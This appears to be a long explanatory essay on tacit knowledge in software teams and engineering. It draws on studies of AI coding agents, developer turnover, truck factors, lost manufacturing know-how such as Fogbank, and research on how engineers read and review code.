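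In one failed task, the agent had to write a function that sets up a system for searching documents and answering questions about them. Its code ran without errors but failed every test. The agent had not entered the language model in a shared register where other components of the project looked it up. Those components would have fallen back on a default model and given wrong results without warning. Nobody had written down that the function must register its model, and the agent's log contains no sign that it suspected anything was missing.

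PRAXIS, the system that Jiang and colleagues built in response, makes the agent practise on the code base before it does any real work:

1. The system picks existing functions that matter to the project, deletes the body of each one, and asks the agent to write it again from a description.
2. It runs the agent's version and the original on the same inputs and reports every difference. The agent gets up to three rounds to revise, and if it still fails, it sees the original.
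3. The agent turns what it got wrong into short notes. Each note records a rule, the situation in which it applies, the evidence for it and a level of confidence.
4. The system attaches each note to the function it concerns and to related functions that call it or are called by it. When the agent later opens one of these functions during a real task, the note appears without the agent having to search for it.

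With these notes, OpenHands solved 42 of the 131 tasks (32.06%). The best rival system running on the same language model solved 36 (27.48%), so PRAXIS's relative gain of 16.7% amounts to six tasks. For the question of tacit knowledge, it is more useful to compare OpenHands with the same agent before practice, which solved 25 tasks.

The improvement varied a great deal with the agent and model. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 131, calculated from the percentages that Jiang and colleagues report.

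| Agent and language model | Without practice notes | With practice notes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5.5 | 21 | 56 |
| OpenHands with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 42 |
| SWE-Agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34 | 46 |
| OpenHands with Qwen3.6-Plus | 34 | 36 |

The projects and their unwritten rules were the same in every row, but the notes helped one model complete 35 more tasks and another only two more. The gain therefore depends on what each model already knows and how well it uses the notes, and does not measure a fixed amount of tacit knowledge in the projects. Surprisingly, GPT-5.5 without notes did worse than two models that are generally less capable, so something other than missing project knowledge may have held it back.

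Jiang and colleagues conclude that tacit knowledge cannot be recovered by directly analysing the source code, but their own figures support a weaker claim. When they skipped the practice and had the notes written straight from the code, OpenHands solved 36 tasks. Reading the code and delivering the results at the right moment therefore accounted for 11 of the 17 additional tasks, and practice added the other six.

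PRAXIS also produces its notes without interviewing anyone. Everything in them was already implicit in the repository, meaning someone could work it out from how the code behaves. Two volunteer engineers checked 75 of the notes and rated their truthfulness 4.28 out of 5 on average. About a third of the notes recorded business rules, and most of the rest explained how to use the project's interfaces or handle errors. The checkers had at least two years' experience, but the projects' own developers would have been better judges of whether the rules were real.

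If the agent practised on the refund job and added a retry, a test with a slow gateway would reveal that the original made only one attempt. The agent could then correctly note that the job must not retry. But no test of the code would reveal the reason, which is that the bank pays every request it receives. A later developer who wanted retries would find the rule with no explanation and might well overrule it.

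### The trial with experienced maintainers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied people who have the tacit knowledge. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from these projects, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI tools for each task.

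The developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%. They took 19% longer when they could use them, but afterwards believed the tools had saved them 20% of their time. Becker and colleagues thought the likely causes included the developers' deep familiarity with their projects and the tools' lack of the developers' unwritten context. An expert who already knows where a change belongs gains little from an assistant that has to search for the place, and she then has to check its work against rules it was never given.

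This result applies to the tools of early 2025, mostly the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR has since tried to repeat it with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) reports that developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, and the range also included no effect. METR did not trust these figures, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and held back tasks they did not want to do without it. It thought the tools were probably more helpful than the figures suggested.

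The change between the two trials limits what we can learn from either about tacit knowledge. The returning developers were still familiar with their projects, and it's unlikely that they had written down most of what they knew. If the tools went from slowing them down to speeding them up, the improvement must have come mainly from the tools and from practice in using them. The original slowdown therefore can't be used to measure how much knowledge the maintainers had that the tools lacked, because it also depended on how long the tools took, how often they made mistakes, and how much checking their output needed.

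### How much can be written down

The studies show that a competent reader sometimes needs more than the written record. Surgeons left out most of their decisions, developers had to wait for colleagues, and an agent with all the relevant source code still failed at most of its tasks. However, none of the studies establishes that most software knowledge is tacit, and the improvement from PRAXIS came entirely from material already in the repository.

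A person or an agent could put into words almost everything the researchers counted. This is partly an effect of the methods, since nobody can count a decision until someone has stated it. What experts cannot state shows up only indirectly, as it did when the chess master rebuilt a board he had seen for five seconds. The figures therefore suggest that much unrecorded knowledge could be recorded, but they don't show how much could not.

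How much tacit knowledge an organisation gets from its engineers depends heavily on how it asks. In Clark's study, a careful interview with one surgeon produced a more complete account than free descriptions by several others. Asking a departing engineer to write down everything she knows is like asking for a free description, and she will probably omit many of her decisions without noticing. Giving her someone else's attempt at a real task and recording what she corrects should work better. Kumar's developers supplied more of their knowledge when they saw what the agent had got wrong, and Naur's group A only had to see group B's proposals to identify their flaws.

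Nobody has measured how much tacit knowledge such an exercise would recover from a software team. In the refund job, it would very likely recover the rule about retries, because the engineer would object as soon as she saw a retry.

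## How the knowledge is gained by building and lost when builders leave

The refund engineer most likely learned the rule about retries by re-sending a batch of refunds, finding on the next statement that some customers had received their money twice, and spending days recovering the extra payments.

Engineers gain much of their unwritten knowledge by changing a system, seeing what breaks and repairing it. Mary Shaw, a software engineering researcher, gives an example in a keynote lecture, *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026). An engineer named Binns worked on software that measures wafers, the silicon discs from which factories make computer chips. His component collected data for its own use. When the manufacturing process changed, he changed the data, and other teams complained because they had come to depend on it. Even fixing a fault could cause trouble, because another team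 might already be correcting for it. Binns might never have learned who else used the data by studying only his own component.

Some of this knowledge also depends on being near the equipment. Shaw once visited a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room. The company found that this gave it less control than it expected. Experienced operators had been noticing early signs of trouble, such as a new smell or a change of sound, as they walked through the plant, and they could not do this from the control room. A newcomer trained only at the screens would presumably never learn what these signs meant.

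Newcomers learn a system faster beside someone who already understands it, but that person has to stay long enough. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) describes a national space research centre where senior engineers passed on the lessons of past failures one to one. Six of the ten participants said that the teams lost these lessons because developers often joined and left. One participant's senior colleague left after she joined. The senior engineers knew they should write more down, but they were short of staff and time.

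If the written record were complete, the remaining engineers could carry on almost as before when a colleague left. A departure is therefore a rough test of how much knowledge nobody had written down. To use departures this way, researchers first have to decide whose departure matters.

### Counting the people a project depends on

Programmers call the smallest number of people whose loss would put a project in serious trouble its truck factor, after the grim question of how many of them a truck would have to hit. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimate it from a repository's history:

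1. List the source files in the latest version, leaving out documentation and code that comes from other projects.
2. Merge accounts that seem to belong to one person, because they share an email address or their names differ by a single character.
3. Record who created each file and who has changed it since.
4. Score each developer's authorship of each file, and decide from the scores who counts as an author.
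5. Remove the developer who is an author of the most files. Repeat until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The number of developers removed is the truck factor.

The score in the fourth step is called the degree of authorship (DOA):

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if she didn't. DL is the number of changes she has made to it, and AC is the number that everyone else has made. The weights come from earlier experiments on other systems, and they make creating a file count for nearly as much as seven changes.

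Suppose the retailer's repository has ten files and three developers, Ines, Omar and Petra. Ines created the file that runs the refund job and has made ten changes to it, while Omar has made four. Her score is 5.51 and his is 3.18. The algorithm divides each score by the highest one for that file, which gives Ines 1 and Omar 0.58. To count as an author, a developer needs more than 0.75 on this scale and an original score of at least 3.293, so only Ines qualifies. If Omar had also made ten changes, his original score would be 4.16 and hers 5.26. His scaled score would then be 0.79, and both would count as authors.

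Once the same calculation is done for the other files, Ines counts as an author of five files, Omar of four and Petra of three. Omar shares one of his files with Ines and another with Petra.

| Developers removed | Files that still have an author | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | Remove Ines, who has the most files |
| Ines | 6 of 10 | Remove Omar |
| Ines and Omar | 3 of 10 | Stop, because fewer than half are left |

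The truck factor is two, but the refund job depends on Ines alone. If she left, most of the repository would still have an author, but the refund job would not. The algorithm also treats every file as equally important and counts only changes to files. If Petra has dealt with the bank for years, she may know exactly why the job must not retry, but she gets no credit because she has never edited the file. A developer who commits AI-written code may get credit without understanding it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how such code affects these kinds of estimates.

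Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub. Forty-five had a truck factor of one and another 42 had a truck factor of two, so about two thirds relied on one or two people. The core of the Linux operating system had the highest value, 57. The results depended on which files they counted. The truck factor of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Apple computers, fell from 250 to 2 when they left out the thousands of short installation recipes that its users contribute.

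They then asked the projects' developers about the results and got usable answers from 62 projects. In 84% of these answers, the developers agreed at least partly that the algorithm had found their main authors. Only 53% agreed at least partly that the project would be in trouble without them, and most of those who disagreed said that other people could take over. Some also objected that the algorithm gave too much weight to people who wrote the code long ago. A developer of the programming language Clojure said that once code is old enough, even its author has to approach it "with essentially fresh eyes". Builders can lose their knowledge of a system without leaving, and the truck factor doesn't measure that loss either.

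### Projects that lost their main developers

Three years later, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, studied what happened when these people left. They calculated the truck factor for each year in the history of 1,932 popular projects, and counted a developer as having left if her last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent one. In 315 projects (16%), all the developers in the truck factor had left at some point. Of those, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that somebody new had done enough work to enter the truck factor. Usually only one person did this, and usually within a year.

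In 41% of the surviving projects, everyone who took over was a newcomer with no commits before the old team left. This happened about fifty times in the sample, and it resembles what Naur called reviving a dead program, which he thought impossible from documents alone. But many successors had more than documents. Of the 33 who answered a survey, 17 had already been using the program, so they knew what it was for and how it behaved. The help respondents mentioned most often was a friendly and active owner or member of the project. Evidently some of the old developers had stopped writing code but still answered questions.

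The successors' main complaints were a lack of time and the difficulty of getting permission to change the repository. Three mentioned a lack of experience. The survey may understate how much of an obstacle missing knowledge is, because it went only to people who had succeeded and not to those who tried to understand an abandoned program and gave up.

In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, most of them less popular than those in the earlier study. About 90% had lost all their main developers at least once, and 27% of those had found a new main developer. Part of the difference between this 90% and the earlier 16% probably comes from different definitions of leaving. Nourry and colleagues counted a developer as gone after a year without commits, even if everybody else had stopped too. Under the earlier definition, a project whose whole team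 stopped at the same time counted as having lost nobody.

The two studies' findings also differ on which projects recover, with survivors younger than the other projects in the first study and older in the second. And a project can fail to survive for reasons unrelated to tacit knowledge. Often nobody needs the program any more, or a better one has replaced it. The survival rates therefore show that strangers can take over a program fairly often, but not how often they tried and failed.

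### Departures, ownership and faults

A company usually can't let an important system lapse, so the effect of a departure is more likely to show up as faults or delays. In *Organizational volatility and its effects on software defects* (2010), Audris Mockus studied a large project at Avaya, a telecommunications company. He found that customers were more likely to report faults in software when developers had recently left the organisation. This would fit with the leavers having taken necessary knowledge with them. However, Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby point out in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (2015) that Avaya was experimenting with outsourcing at the time and layoffs were common. Layoffs can damage morale and push work onto people who are already busy, so the faults might have increased even if the leavers had written everything down.

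*Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Palyart and colleagues) found that quality suffered in open-source projects where newcomers were active. Earlier research in industry had found harm from leavers but none from newcomers. The difference may arise because companies can start newcomers on easy tasks under supervision, while open-source newcomers often choose their own tasks. Newcomers' ignorance of a project's unwritten rules is as plausible a cause of faults as the departure of people who knew them.

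Researchers who study code ownership test whether it helps to have one person who knows a piece of code well. In *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues measured what share of the work on each component of Windows Vista and Windows 7 its main contributor had done. Components had fewer failures when they had a strong owner and more when they had many low-expertise contributors. In *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (2010), Gall, Devanbu and colleagues also found the relationship in the programming tool Eclipse and the Firefox browser, but its strength varied between projects. Some of the relationship may not be due to knowledge, because a difficult component may need changes from many people and fail often whoever owns it.

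If ownership does prevent faults, managers face a dilemma. Giving each component an owner who knows it thoroughly also leaves many components dependent on a single person (a truck factor of one).

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (2016), Rigby, Zhou and colleagues tried to estimate how bad the losses could get. They credited each line of code to the last person who changed it, and called a file abandoned when at least 90% of its lines belonged to people who had left. They then counted the newly abandoned files in each quarter and calculated the average for the worst 5% of quarters, a measure borrowed from finance. A project at Avaya had an average of 209 newly abandoned files per quarter, and an average of 797 in the worst 5% of quarters.

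The second figure is less reliable than it looks. *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, by Nassif and Robillard, notes that the Avaya data covered only eight quarters, so the worst 5% amounts to less than one quarter and the estimate comes from a curve fitted to those eight quarters. Nassif and Robillard repeated the study on eight open-source projects, including Chromium, the basis of Google's browser. They again found that most quarters brought small losses and a few brought very large ones. They also found that abandoned files often stayed in a project for a long time without anyone changing or deleting them.

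An abandoned file, like one of Naur's dead programs, may do no harm until somebody needs to change it. A count of abandoned files therefore measures a project's risk, not the damage it has suffered.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for American submarine missiles. The United States stopped making Fogbank after the 1980s, but in 2000 officials decided to start again so that they could refurbish the warheads. By then, Fogbank's makers had lost their experienced staff. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, had also lost almost all its knowledge of how to make the material, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

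In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) blamed this on sparse records and the departure of nearly all the expert staff. The NNSA, in answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, agreed that retirements had made the work harder, but said that any new production line for such a complex material would have had difficulties. According to the GAO, the production problems cost almost $70 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by about a year.

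The NNSA built a new plant and followed the old process as well as it could, but the product was not right. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, explains that the original Fogbank had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and that its makers had not known this. According to the popular history site Historic Mysteries, modern cleaning methods, which did not exist when the first plant was running, were removing the substance that produced the impurity.

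Interviews with the retired makers could not have recovered this fact, because none of them knew it. They were like the laser builder whose transformer had a helpful property that everyone thought insignificant. The knowledge was not tacit in the usual sense, since no one held it. The old process worked because a condition happened to be met, and a detailed analysis of the old ingredients would have helped more than the makers' memories.

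The successors came to understand Fogbank better than the people who first made it, and they could control the impurity deliberately. The NNSA says the new material is at least as good as the old, but it is judging its own product, which outsiders can't examine. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, supporters of a new warhead design cited the lost knowledge of Fogbank as a reason to stop refurbishing old warheads. The group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, replies that Fogbank production resumed once the government gave it some emphasis.

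### Submarines and bombs after a pause in design

A design team that has nothing to design for several years can lose its ability even if it keeps its documents. Britain designed its Vanguard submarines in the 1980s and did not order the next class, Astute, until 1997. The navy expected the first Astute boat in 2005 and commissioned it in 2010. *Learning from Experience* (Schank et al., 2011), a review of the programme by the research organisation RAND, lists the gap in design work among the main causes of the delay. Experienced designers had left the shipyard, and in 2003 the programme brought in Electric Boat, an American submarine builder whose engineers had continued to design submarines.

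The Ministry of Defence had also cut its own technical staff and handed much of its responsibility for the design to the contractor, and the shipyard was using three-dimensional design software on a submarine for the first time. Any of these changes could have caused delays by itself, so nobody can say how many of the five years were due to lost knowledge. Electric Boat's help does suggest that the missing knowledge was not specific to Astute, since the company's engineers knew how to design a submarine but had not worked on that one before.

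Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi took this reasoning much further in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that if all design stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense be uninvented, and a later government that wanted them would have to reinvent them rather than simply copy them. Weapons designers they interviewed said that their computer programs gave only approximate answers and that good designs depended on judgement acquired through experience, including tests. The argument challenges the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the physics is in the textbooks.

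They also drew on the history of how nuclear weapons spread. British scientists had worked on the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, but Britain still took more than five years, from early 1947 to late 1952, to develop and test its own. The objection is that Britain also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which took much of that time however much the designers knew.

An American experiment counts against the stronger version of the argument. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and it judged the result credible. Nobody built the bomb, so the experiment didn't test the kind of manufacturing knowledge whose absence caused the trouble with Fogbank. But it suggests that capable people can reinvent more than practitioners expect, particularly when they already know it can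 be done.

### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026, Charles Poon, a vice president of the carmaker Ford, told reporters that the company had mistakenly expected AI and Ford's existing design requirements to produce high-quality cars. Jacobs, in *Ford learned the hard way that AI can't replace experienced engineers*, reports the executives' explanation that experienced engineers had left and that much of what they knew had never entered the data Ford used to train its systems.

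Ford has since brought in or promoted more than 350 experienced engineers. They train younger colleagues, look for design problems before parts reach the factory, and help choose the data for the AI systems. Poon said that experts had left before the company used their knowledge, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough* describes the 350 as a mix of new hires and rehires over three years. Some headlines claimed that Ford had rehired people it had replaced with AI, and International Business Times UK's *AI Backfires at Ford* says that the company sacked hundreds of engineers to replace them with AI, but Poon's quoted words don't support that.

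In 2026 Ford came first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality, with 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles than before. The veterans may deserve some of the credit, but Ford had also set up a 40-person team to check software quality and added more than 100,000 AI-driven tests. Its earlier troubles had several causes, including disrupted supplies during the pandemic and departments that worked in isolation. The case is good evidence that Ford's managers came to believe they had undervalued experience, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the engineers they hired.

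### What recovery costs

Successors often recover a system, but the effort it takes depends a good deal on how the builders left. For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice* (2021), Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies and collected 41 situations in which a departure had caused knowledge loss. He sorted the departures by whether they were sudden or expected, permanent or temporary, and complete or partial. A colleague who retires after a long handover and still answers questions by phone takes far less knowledge away than one who leaves without notice.

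A colleague who stays at the company may still be unavailable. One developer told Robillard that a team had moved to another project after the handover and was too busy even to answer questions. Another interviewee said some colleagues guarded what they knew because their livelihood depended on it, much as the laser scientists had guarded their lead over rival laboratories.

Even when a team recovers lost knowledge, doing so takes time it would otherwise spend on new work. One of Robillard's interviewees described working out a system backwards from its code and hunting for documents that somebody had probably written. For him, the team's delivery speed suffered most. This lost time can cost a company more than it saves by letting people go. Nassif and Robillard mention Delta Air Lines, which saved on wages when many experienced mechanics left in the 1990s but paid more overall because the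 remaining mechanics worked less efficiently.

In a 2015 survey by Avelino and colleagues, open-source developers named documentation more often than anything else as protection against such losses. The developers of an extension to Homebrew reported no trouble after losing its only main author. They credited thorough documentation, but also colleagues who were ready to explain the project's rules to newcomers. In another project, problems went unsolved for a long time after the main author left, until a developer offered to take over.

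AI tools may help recover some of the lost knowledge. Shaw describes several papers from a 2026 conference on software architecture in which researchers used AI to work out a system's design from its code. The tools largely found the modules and how they depended on each other, but mostly failed to recover the ideas that had led the designers to arrange them that way. A successor with such a tool could quickly find the refund job and everything connected to it, but she would still have to discover why it tries only once.

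## How engineers read and review code that colleagues wrote

An engineer who takes over the refund job has to work out what it does before she can judge it. Researchers call this program comprehension. A reviewer does it too, on a smaller scale, because she has to understand a proposed change well enough to accept it or send it back.

### Working out what a program does

Most engineers begin by guessing what the code is for. A newcomer who sees the name of the refund job, a list of approved refunds and a call to the bank can guess within a minute that the job pays customers back. She uses this guess to decide what to look for next, but it relies on names and comments, which may be out of date.

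She also looks for patterns she knows from other programs, such as a loop over a list or a call with a time limit. General experience helps her most here, but it can mislead her when a program breaks the usual pattern for a good reason, as the refund job does.

She traces the code to check her guess. She might follow the amount of one refund from the database to the request sent to the bank, or follow the calls from one function to the next. Tracing is slow, but it can establish exactly what the job does after a timeout. It can't show her what the bank's code does, because that code isn't in the repository.

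An engineer can also run a colleague's program, pause it and look at the values it holds. This corrects mistakes she made while reading the code, but only for the inputs she tries. If she runs it with a fake gateway, she sees how the fake behaves, which may differ from the real gateway.

The repository's history sometimes gives the reason for a piece of code, but it seldom records changes that people decided against. If someone had added a retry and then removed it after customers received double payments, the commit message would probably mention it. If the builder instead knew from the start that the bank's practice made a retry unsafe, she never wrote one, and no commit explains why it is missing.

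Engineers can learn the unrecorded reasons behind code by asking its author. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) found that reviewers at Microsoft often had to ask. They read the author's description, tried running the code and sent emails, and 20% to 40% of the time they talked to the author in person.

### How long it takes

Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Program Comprehension*, recorded 3,148 hours of computer activity by 78 professional developers over two weeks. The developers worked on seven projects at two Chinese outsourcing companies. The researchers' software logged activity in many applications, including web browsers, and divided the time into navigation, editing, comprehension and other work.

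Developers spent about 58% of their time on comprehension. Junior developers spent a larger share than senior ones, and people maintaining a released product spent a larger share than people still developing one.

The figure depends on what counts as comprehension. Xia and colleagues classed searching for a function or clicking a link as navigation, and counting these as comprehension would raise the total. The software inferred what people were doing from signs such as a drifting mouse. It left out idle periods, which included meetings, so a conversation at a colleague's desk probably didn't count. Earlier estimates ran from 35% to 70%, but they came mostly from students. All of these measurements predate coding agents, so the shares may be different now.

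### From inspection meetings to lightweight review

In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM published a formal procedure, called an inspection, for examining other people's code. According to *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, it covered up to 250 lines at a time. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, list its six steps, and Zhang (2025), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, a set of slides about Bacchelli and Bird's paper, explains what happens in each:

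1. *Planning.* The organisers set the scope and goals and assign roles.
2. *Overview.* The author presents the work, and the reviewers ask questions.
3. *Preparation.* Each reviewer studies the code alone, using a checklist.
4. *Inspection meeting.* All the reviewers meet in person to look for defects.
5. *Rework.* The author fixes the problems they found.
6. *Follow-up.* A final review confirms that the author has dealt with all of them.

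The overview gave reviewers some of the author's unwritten knowledge before they had to judge anything. Researchers broadly agree that inspections were good at finding defects, but the process took a lot of time. Bacchelli and Bird cite an estimate that scheduling problems wasted 20% of an inspection's time from start to finish.

Most organisations now use a lighter form of review, such as GitHub's pull requests. Reviewers work from the diff and don't need to hold a meeting.

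Google's code review process is especially light. Sadowski and colleagues analysed about 9 million changes from 2014 to 2016, when the company's developers were making about 20,000 each working day. The median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review finished in less than four hours. Other researchers had found median review times of 15 to 20 hours at Microsoft.

A written description has largely replaced the overview, but reviewers don't always find it enough. One developer told Bacchelli and Bird that people may say they are doing one thing while they are doing many more. Google partly makes up for this through its choice of reviewers. Someone responsible for that part of the code normally has to approve the change, and a tool suggests people who have recently edited or reviewed the same files, so a stranger to the code seldom has to judge it alone.

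### What reviewers find and what they miss

In Bacchelli and Bird's surveys, developers and managers most often named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, with 44% of each group ranking it first. But only 14% of the 570 review comments they sorted from across Microsoft concerned defects. The largest group, at 29%, suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused lines. The next largest group was questions and answers about what the change did and why.

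Most of the defects were also fairly simple. Of the 78 comments about them, 65 were about logic errors, such as a wrong condition, six were about higher-level problems, and five were about security. A senior developer said he had seen quite a few reviews in which someone commented on the formatting and overlooked a security problem.

The 14% may be too low, because Bacchelli and Bird sampled only discussions with at least two comments. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015), a later study at Microsoft, found that a comment without a reply was more likely to be useful, because an author who agrees often just fixes the code. The earlier sample would therefore have missed some straightforward reports of defects.

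At Google, two of the 44 developers who answered a survey about a recent change said that the review comments had found a bug. That is a small share, but the typical change was only 24 lines long. If the same rate held for all 20,000 daily changes, reviewers would catch about 900 bugs a day. The survey is too small to support that number, but it shows that review could be worthwhile even if most reviews find nothing wrong.

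One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. Google also wanted more than one person to be familiar with each piece of code. By that standard, a comment about readability serves review's main purpose even if it finds no bug.

Review comments show only what reviewers noticed, so to find out what they missed, researchers have to compare reviews with faults discovered later. McIntosh and colleagues did this in 2014 for three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They found more defects after release in components where fewer changes had been reviewed or where reviewers had taken little part. The link may not be causal, since a team in a hurry may both write worse code and skip reviews. Kononenko and colleagues found in 2015 that a large share of the changes reviewers accepted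 at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had introduced bugs.

### Reviewers who already know the file

Developers believe that people review code better when they know it. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% said it took longer to review files they didn't know, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback. One developer wrote that "understanding isn't very deep" with unfamiliar code, even after a long time.

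Bosu and colleagues tested this belief on a large scale. They first interviewed seven Microsoft developers, who rated 145 comments on their own changes. The developers valued comments that pointed out a fault, a situation they hadn't considered or a better way of doing something. They did not consider it useful when a reviewer praised the code or asked questions only to understand it.

The researchers then rated another 844 comments themselves and used all the ratings to train a program to recognise useful comments. The strongest sign of a useful comment was that the author later changed the code within one line of it. The program misjudged about 17% of comments. The researchers ran the program on 1.5 million comments from Azure, Bing, Exchange, Office and Visual Studio, and looked at how much experience each reviewer had with the file.

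| Reviewer's earlier experience of the file | Share of comments that were useful, across the five projects |
|---|---|
| Had never reviewed it | 32–37% |
| Had reviewed it before | 65–71% |
| Had reviewed it about five times or more | 70–80% |
| Had never changed it | 60–67% |
| Had changed it at least once | 63–74% |

Having reviewed a file mattered much more than having changed it. Developers who had changed a file ten times did no better than those who had changed it once. Bosu and colleagues suggest that many teams let newcomers review a file before letting them edit it, so a developer making her first change has usually read the file already.

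The reviewers' comments improved with repeated reading, and most of the improvement came within about five reviews, which is encouraging for engineers who have to judge code they did not build. Each review also put the reviewer in touch with an author who could answer her questions and correct her mistaken objections. Naur thought newcomers had to acquire the theory of a program by working alongside people who had it, and repeated review gives them a little of that contact.

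Knowledge of the company also helped. In four of the five projects, the share of useful comments rose during a reviewer's first year at Microsoft (from 60% to 68% in Office, for example) and then levelled off. Working in the same team as the code's author made almost no difference. Reviewers from other teams did slightly better, but by less than 1.5 percentage points in all but one project.

The size of the effect is less certain than it appears in the table, partly because of how the researchers defined usefulness. First-time reviewers ask more questions, and a question usually counts as useful only if the author changes something. Suppose a colleague had written the retry in the refund job, and a first-time reviewer asked what the bank did with a repeated request. If the author replied that banks recognise duplicates and left the code alone, the program would probably classify the question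 as not useful, even though it was the most important one to ask about that change.

The measure is also a proportion of the comments that reviewers wrote, so it doesn't count the faults they failed to mention. A reviewer who writes a single good comment and misses nine defects gets a perfect score. Knowing a file well might even make someone read it less carefully, which this study couldn't have detected.

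Authors choose reviewers whose opinion they value, and those people are likely to be asked again. Some of the difference between first-time and repeat reviewers may therefore have existed before they reviewed the file. Selection is unlikely to explain all of it, since the useful share roughly doubled in all five projects, but five reviews won't necessarily make an engineer an expert on a file.

Bosu and colleagues advise code authors to include at least one or two experienced reviewers, and to involve inexperienced ones as well so that they can learn. Otherwise, only one person may end up knowing the file.

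### The limits on size and speed

Guides to code review often advise reading no more than 200 to 400 lines at once, no faster than about 500 lines an hour, and for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. The advice goes back to a study at Cisco by SmartBear, which sells review software. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* (2006) summarises the results of the study, in which 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code over ten months.

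The study used SmartBear's own product, and Conley wrote in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that it read "a bit like a sales pitch". SmartBear's accounts also differ on where the developers were. The company's founder told Dr. Dobb's that they were in San Jose, Boulder, Hyderabad and Budapest, while SmartBear's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* lists Bangalore, Budapest and San José.

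SmartBear measured a review's effectiveness by its defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines. Density fell sharply once a review covered more than 200 lines, and the company concluded that reviewers were missing more defects. But large changes may contain fewer defects per line. At Google, Sadowski and colleagues found that changes of more than about 1,250 lines drew fewer comments on average, because they often consisted of generated code or large deletions. To measure effectiveness, SmartBear would have needed to know how many defects the code contained.

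The totals are also odd, because 3.2 million lines across 2,500 reviews average 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum. Either a few reviews were very large, or Cisco's developers regularly far exceeded the recommended limits.

The limit on speed has a different problem. AgileConnection's summary says to expect reviewers to find about 15 defects an hour. If that rate stayed the same however fast they read, defect density would follow from simple arithmetic:

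defects per 1,000 lines = 1,000 × (defects found per hour ÷ lines read per hour)

A reviewer would find 60 defects per 1,000 lines at 250 lines an hour, 30 at 500, and 15 at 1,000. Reading faster means finding fewer defects in the same code, but the decline is smooth, with no sudden change at 500 lines an hour. A team has to decide how much time it is willing to spend on more thorough reviews.

SmartBear derived its time limit from its other two limits, 400 lines per review and 400 lines an hour, but a one-hour maximum doesn't follow from them. Dividing 400 lines by 400 lines an hour gives the *shortest* time that a reviewer should spend on a 400-line change. Someone who reads 200 lines an hour keeps to both limits and takes two hours. SmartBear adds that people's concentration generally drops after 60 to 90 minutes. That may well be true, but the article cites no study that shows it.

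The general advice to keep changes small has better support. Bosu and colleagues found that the share of useful comments fell as the number of files in a change rose, and Google strongly encourages small changes. Neither that finding nor Google's advice supports a cut-off at 200 or 400 lines. The right size for a change surely depends on the reader too, since someone who knows a file has less to work out.

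Another finding from Cisco is more relevant to tacit knowledge. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added explanatory notes before the review started, and reviewers found hardly any defects. The authors may have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only what the author mentioned. SmartBear examined 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because many reviewers disputed the notes and considered effects elsewhere in the code. A trial that gave reviewers the same changes with and without notes would have been more convincing.

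An author's notes record some of his reasoning. If he writes that the retry is safe because the bank ignores duplicates, he has stated an assumption that the diff didn't show, and a reviewer can now ask how he knows.

### What a reviewer who did not build the system can judge

An outside reviewer is best able to check whether the code behaves correctly in particular cases. She can trace a value, notice a wrong condition or ask about a case the author forgot. Most of the defects in Bacchelli and Bird's sample were of this kind. Finding them depends more on care and general skill than on knowledge of the system's history. However, the developers Bacchelli and Bird surveyed said that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review.

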